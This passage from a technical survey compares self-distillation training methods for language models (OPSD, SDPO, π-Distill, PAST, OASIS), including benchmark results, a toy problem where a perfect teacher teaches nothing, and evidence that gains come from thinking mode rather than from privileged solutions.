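which is zero when p and q agree on every token v. *Forward KL* is KL(p_T ‖ p_S), and *reverse KL* is KL(p_S ‖ p_T). Each update treats the copy's probabilities as fixed, so only the student moves.

### Three methods and the gains first claimed

Two groups independently proposed this kind of training in early 2026. In *on-policy self-distillation* (OPSD), the copy receives a written solution and keeps the model's original parameters throughout. The loss is forward KL, with a cap on each token's contribution. In *self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO), the copy receives feedback, such as a failed program's error message, along with a successful attempt by the same model if there is one. SDPO slowly updates the copy's parameters toward the model's during training, and its loss is reverse KL.

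Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, introduced a third method, π-Distill, for learning from a stronger model whose actions are visible but whose reasoning is hidden. Here the copy writes the attempts itself, with a record of the stronger model's actions to help it, and training improves the copy and the student together. They share one set of parameters, and the objective is

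J = α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student,

J_teacher = E[R] − β KL(π_T ‖ π_S),

J_student = E[ (π_S / π_T) R ] − β KL(π_T ‖ π_S),

where R is the reward for the task, π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the copy and the student give to an attempt, and both averages are over the copy's attempts. The copy therefore learns to use the extra information without moving too far from what the student would do. Penaloza and colleagues also tested a method that they call OPSD, but theirs adds a task reward and uses reverse KL.

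The first results were promising. According to Robert and Qader, OPSD's inventors reported that a small Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from 36.7% to 43.9% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American school students. OPSD matched or beat GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, using one attempt of at most 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens each. The 43.9% was the best score during training, and the final score was 41.1%. AIME has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds over 3 points.

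*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that SDPO's inventors claimed a 7.6% improvement over GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of competitive programming problems.

π-Distill made larger gains on tasks that require a model to use software tools. Penaloza and colleagues trained an 8B Qwen3 model on 45 travel-planning tasks and tested it on 180 others. It scored 23.6% before training, 27.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and between 40.7% and 44.1% after π-Distill, depending on α. Fine-tuning on the stronger model's full reasoning and then using reinforcement learning gave 32.3%.

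### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*, construct a problem in which the copy always succeeds but teaches the student nothing. The task is to write T digits that are either all 0 or all 1. The student chooses each digit at random, so its chance of success is 2^(1−T), which is 1 in 8 for four digits and about 1 in 524,000 for 20.

The copy can see the student's complete attempt, so it looks up the last digit and predicts that digit at every position. If the copy wrote an answer this way, it would repeat one digit T times and always be right.

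Suppose the student writes 0110. The copy predicts 0 at all four positions, so training makes 0 more likely at the start, after 0, after 01 and after 011. But the student is equally likely to write 0111, and then the copy predicts 1 at all four. Over many attempts these effects cancel, because the copy's average prediction at each position is half 0 and half 1, the same as the student's own prediction before training.

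The student could succeed every time without the hidden digit by repeating its own first digit. Reinforcement learning would push it towards this because, with four digits, repeating the first leaves a 1 in 4 chance of success, while changing it leaves none. The copy's predictions never reveal this rule because the copy relies on the hidden digit.

With forward KL, the student learns the copy's average prediction, as any student of a better-informed expert does. If q_z is the copy's prediction with hidden context z, q̄ is that average and p is the student's prediction, then

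E[KL(q_z ‖ p)] = E[KL(q_z ‖ q̄)] + E[KL(q̄ ‖ p)].

The student can reduce only the second term. In the digit problem the second term is zero from the start, so a large disagreement between the copy and the student does not mean the student has much to learn.

Feng and colleagues also prove a condition under which copying helps. Let Q(h, a) be the chance of success if the student writes token a after history h and then finishes alone. A small step towards the copy's average improves the student if, on average, the copy shifts probability towards tokens with a higher Q. The copy's shift towards "68" in the multiplication problem meets this condition, because a student that writes "68" is more likely to reach 408 without help.

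The direction of the KL divergence also affects what an uncertain student learns. Suppose a copy that can see the patient's condition gives the matching drug a probability of 0.9, drug C 0.099 and the harmful drug 0.001. With forward KL, the student learns the ordinary average of these probabilities across patients, and gives drug A 54% of the time, drug B 36% and drug C 10%. With reverse KL, the best match is proportional to exp(E[log q_z(a) | h]), which is very low for any drug that the copy almost rules out for some patients. The student then gives drug C 57% of the time, drug A 34% and drug B 9%. This happens only because the copy gives C a much higher probability than the harmful drug. If it gave each of them 0.05, the student would give C 10% of the time under reverse KL too.

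OPSD's cap causes a further departure from the average. If the copy gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.8, the token contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.11, to the loss before capping. This is above the usual cap of 0.05, so raising the student's probability slightly would not lower the token's capped contribution. Hossain and colleagues prove that training then lowers the token's probability, because it still raises the probabilities of the uncapped tokens and all the probabilities must sum to 1. The cap affected about 30% of the tokens in their tests.

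### Doubt disappears from the working

A solver who does not know the answer has to try an approach, notice that it may be wrong, and try another. These steps take time and often change nothing, but they provide information, like the doctor's test. A copy that has seen the solution has little need for them.

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured the difference. They chose 100 mathematics problems that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved between an eighth and half of the time. They then had the model answer these problems with different amounts of help and counted its uses of ten words that often signal doubt: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

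| What the model received | Average score | Length in tokens | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the problem | 0.30 | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The solution without its working | 0.78 | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer it had written with the full solution | 0.95 | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| The full solution | 0.98 | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The full solution cut the number of doubt words by 95%. Much of this drop came from shorter answers, but doubt words also became about a third as common in the remaining text.

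The researchers then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct answers that it had written without help or 800 that it had written with the full solution. The unguided answers lowered its AIME 2024 score only slightly, from 54.79 to 51.04, but the guided answers lowered it to 20.21. On MATH500, an easier test, its score fell from 92.19 to 90.93 with the unguided answers and to 65.52 with the guided ones. Because every answer in both sets was correct, a developer who checked only for errors would have found nothing wrong with the harmful set.

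This experiment does not separate the effect of doubt from that of length. The guided answers averaged about 2,000 tokens and the unguided ones about 12,000, so the model may have learned to stop too soon. To test the effect of doubt directly, Kim and colleagues trained the same model with GRPO but penalised every doubt word, even in correct answers. Performance fell, though less than with SDPO, and the answers again became shorter. Suppressing these words can therefore do harm by itself. But words such as "alternatively" and "check" also introduce new steps, so the harm may come from losing those steps rather than from sounding more certain. Unlike the final confidence ratings that calibration rewards improve, expressions of doubt in the working can change which answer the model reaches.

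SDPO had a similar effect when the researchers used it to train a model on about 14,000 mathematics problems. When the copy saw the full solution, the model's AIME 2024 accuracy fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7 to 56.0. The loss was smaller when the copy saw the solution without its working. It was larger when the copy was updated along with the student during training, probably because the two then made each other more confident.

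### Why chemistry improved

SDPO worked well on chemistry questions, where it also shortened the answers. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between chemistry and mathematics to the variety of the problems. The 2,400 chemistry questions came in only six main types, such as balancing reactions and calculating molecular weights, and the test questions were of the same types. A model that has learned a reliable procedure for each type loses little by leaving out its doubts. The mathematics problems were far more varied, and the test problems often required a new approach.

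To test this explanation, they trained another model on 1, 8, 64, 128 or 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems, and its answers were up to eight times shorter. With 512, GRPO did better. On unfamiliar test problems, GRPO improved as the number of training problems grew, while SDPO made the model worse, most of all when there were few training problems.

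Adhinarta and colleagues found the same contrast between familiar and unfamiliar questions in the sciences. They trained an 8B Qwen3 model on one of five subjects at a time and tested it on all of them.

| Training subject | Same subject, untrained | Same subject, SDPO | Same subject, GRPO | Change in other subjects, SDPO | Change in other subjects, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
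| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Chemistry has both SDPO's largest advantage over GRPO and its largest loss elsewhere. The science questions were also multiple choice with four options, so long reasoning may have mattered less.

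### Results on unseen coding problems

SDPO's original coding experiment used the same 131 problems for training and testing, so a model could score well by remembering solutions to them. Training used only half of each problem's test cases, and the evaluation used all of them.

Adhinarta and colleagues divided the problems into two equal sets, trained on one and tested on both. The table shows the change in percentage points after 200 training steps, averaged over four runs.

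| Model | SDPO, training problems with unseen test cases | SDPO, unseen problems | GRPO, unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The first column shows why the original test was misleading. A program that correctly solves a problem usually passes the hidden test cases too, so withholding those cases does not test whether the model can solve a different problem. SDPO also produced fewer distinct programs per training problem than GRPO, as expected if it was memorising solutions.

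The original comparison also stopped early, after about 80 steps. Adhinarta and colleagues confirmed that SDPO was ahead of GRPO on the training problems at that point, but GRPO overtook it after about 160 steps with both Qwen models. With Olmo, SDPO stayed ahead on the training problems but fell far behind on unseen ones.

### What the solution adds

Several studies found that OPSD works about as well when the copy hasn't seen the solution, so its results need a different explanation. Qwen3 models can either write long working before they answer (*thinking mode*) or answer directly. In the original OPSD experiments, the copy was in thinking mode and the student answered directly, so the copy had both the solution and thinking mode, and the student had neither.

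Adhinarta and colleagues varied each difference separately. The table gives the 8B model's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions. Before training, the model averaged 19.3% when it answered directly and 63.1% in thinking mode.

| Copy's mode in training | Student's mode in the test | Copy sees the right solution | Copy sees no solution | Copy sees another problem's solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
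| Thinking | Direct | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.2 |
| Direct | Direct | 19.5 | 20.4 | 19.1 |
| Thinking | Thinking | 65.0 | 65.3 | 65.1 |
| Direct | Thinking | 64.6 | 64.5 | 64.9 |

The gains are large only when the copy thinks before answering and the student answers directly, and they are largest when the copy is not given a solution. These students had learned to write out their working even in direct mode. Some produced the marker that closes a block of thinking, although they had not opened one.

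Two studies from September 2026 reached similar conclusions. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3 model in thinking mode. The models' average accuracy was 53.5% before training, 56.2% after ordinary OPSD and 55.4% after training with a copy that had not seen the solution. When both the copy and the student were in thinking mode during training, so that the copy had no better style of reasoning to pass on, accuracy fell by 2.8 points. Longer training generally made the results worse, although some models made small gains from short attempts.

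*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) compared six versions of the privileged information for the same mathematics problems, from the bare answer to the complete working. On 384 test problems, a 1.7B Qwen model gained 1.80 points with no reference, 1.67 with the answer to a different problem, and 3.10 with the best version, a polished solution. The 1.30-point difference between the polished solution and no reference was not statistically significant after correcting for the six comparisons. Another model, SmolLM3-3B, gained 2 points more with the complete working than with no reference, but fell below its original score later in training. A small benefit from the solution is therefore plausible, at least for some models.

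Their results also complicate the explanation based on doubt. The copy reduced the probability of words such as "wait" and "check" in both long thinking attempts and short direct ones, but accuracy fell only with the long attempts. Weakening the training signal on those words barely changed how often the student used them. The suppression that Kim and colleagues measured may therefore do much damage only in long thinking attempts.

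The copy does use the solution. Hossain and colleagues cut the student's attempts short and had either the student or the copy finish them. When the original attempt had failed, a 1.7B copy with the solution reached the right answer 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the student alone and 32% for a copy with an unrelated solution. When the original attempt had succeeded, the figures were 99% for the copy with the solution and 95% for the student alone. The solution helps the copy most on failed attempts, but that is also where the copy's advice depends most on information the student doesn't have.

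At 1.7B, only 28% of the training attempts reached a correct answer, so most of the teaching was on attempts that did not. The SDPO paper had suggested that self-distillation works better in larger models, but the gain from OPSD shrank with model size, from 3.05 points at 1.7B to 1.98 at 4B and 0.14 at 8B.

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction of self-distillation's first updates with that of the update that would most increase reward on unseen problems. They used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. On Qwen models, all 24 versions of OPSD scored between −0.205 and −0.067. SDPO scored −0.167, +0.013 and +0.062 on the three models in the coding experiment, while GRPO scored +0.121, +0.070 and +0.422. The measure applies only to very small steps from the starting point, so a negative value does not rule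 out a gain from full training. For example, OPSD with a thinking copy scored below zero but greatly improved direct answers.

### The case for self-distillation and proposed repairs

The strongest evidence for privileged information comes from tasks where the model rarely succeeds alone. Before training, the 8B model that Penaloza and colleagues used completed only about 3% of customer-service tasks for a shop. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 23.9%, and π-Distill to about 30%. π-Distill also did better on seven search tasks that were not part of the training, where ordinary reinforcement learning left the model worse than before. Adhinarta and colleagues found the opposite for SDPO and GRPO. One likely reason is that π-Distill rewards success directly, whereas SDPO trains only on agreement with the copy. The tasks also differ, because a record of a stronger model's actions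 can reveal a plan that the student would almost never find by itself.

Adhinarta and colleagues accept that self-distillation may be useful where no program can check the answers. They did not test newer versions, some of which combine it with rewards. In one that Li and colleagues describe, the reward determines whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the copy determines only the size of the change. Another version uses GRPO for correct attempts and self-distillation for failed ones.

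Hossain and colleagues recommend almost the reverse. Their method, OASIS, samples several attempts at each problem and applies the OPSD loss to the shortest one with a correct final answer. The copy sees another of the student's attempts, usually one that failed, instead of a written solution. OASIS raised scores by 3.2 to 3.8 points over the untrained model at all three sizes, and at 8B it beat OPSD by 3.05 points. It has to generate many more attempts, and it needs an answer key to select them. Because OASIS works without a written solution, it is further evidence that OPSD's gains come mostly from something else.

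Feng and colleagues propose PAST, which trains the copy before it teaches. The copy sees both the solution and the student's complete attempt. If the attempt was correct, the copy learns to predict what the student would have written, so that it leaves correct work unchanged. If the attempt failed, the copy is rewarded for finding a successful continuation and penalized for straying far from the student. On a 1.7B model, PAST averaged 48.4% on three competitions, against 42.8% for OPSD and 40.5% for GRPO. Showing an untrained copy the attempt added only 0.6 points to OPSD, and training the copy without showing it the attempt added 0.1. On a 4B model, the average rose by only 0.8 points in a single run, and the AIME 2024 score fell.

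A developer can also write the lessons down and check them before the student uses them. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher that knows how research projects turned out to revise the written rules a model uses to judge new proposals. The method rejects any rule that depends on information unavailable when the proposal was made, and keeps the others only if they improve judgements on separate examples. In the doctor's case, this check would reject "give drug A to patients with condition 1" but could accept "test before choosing between A and B".
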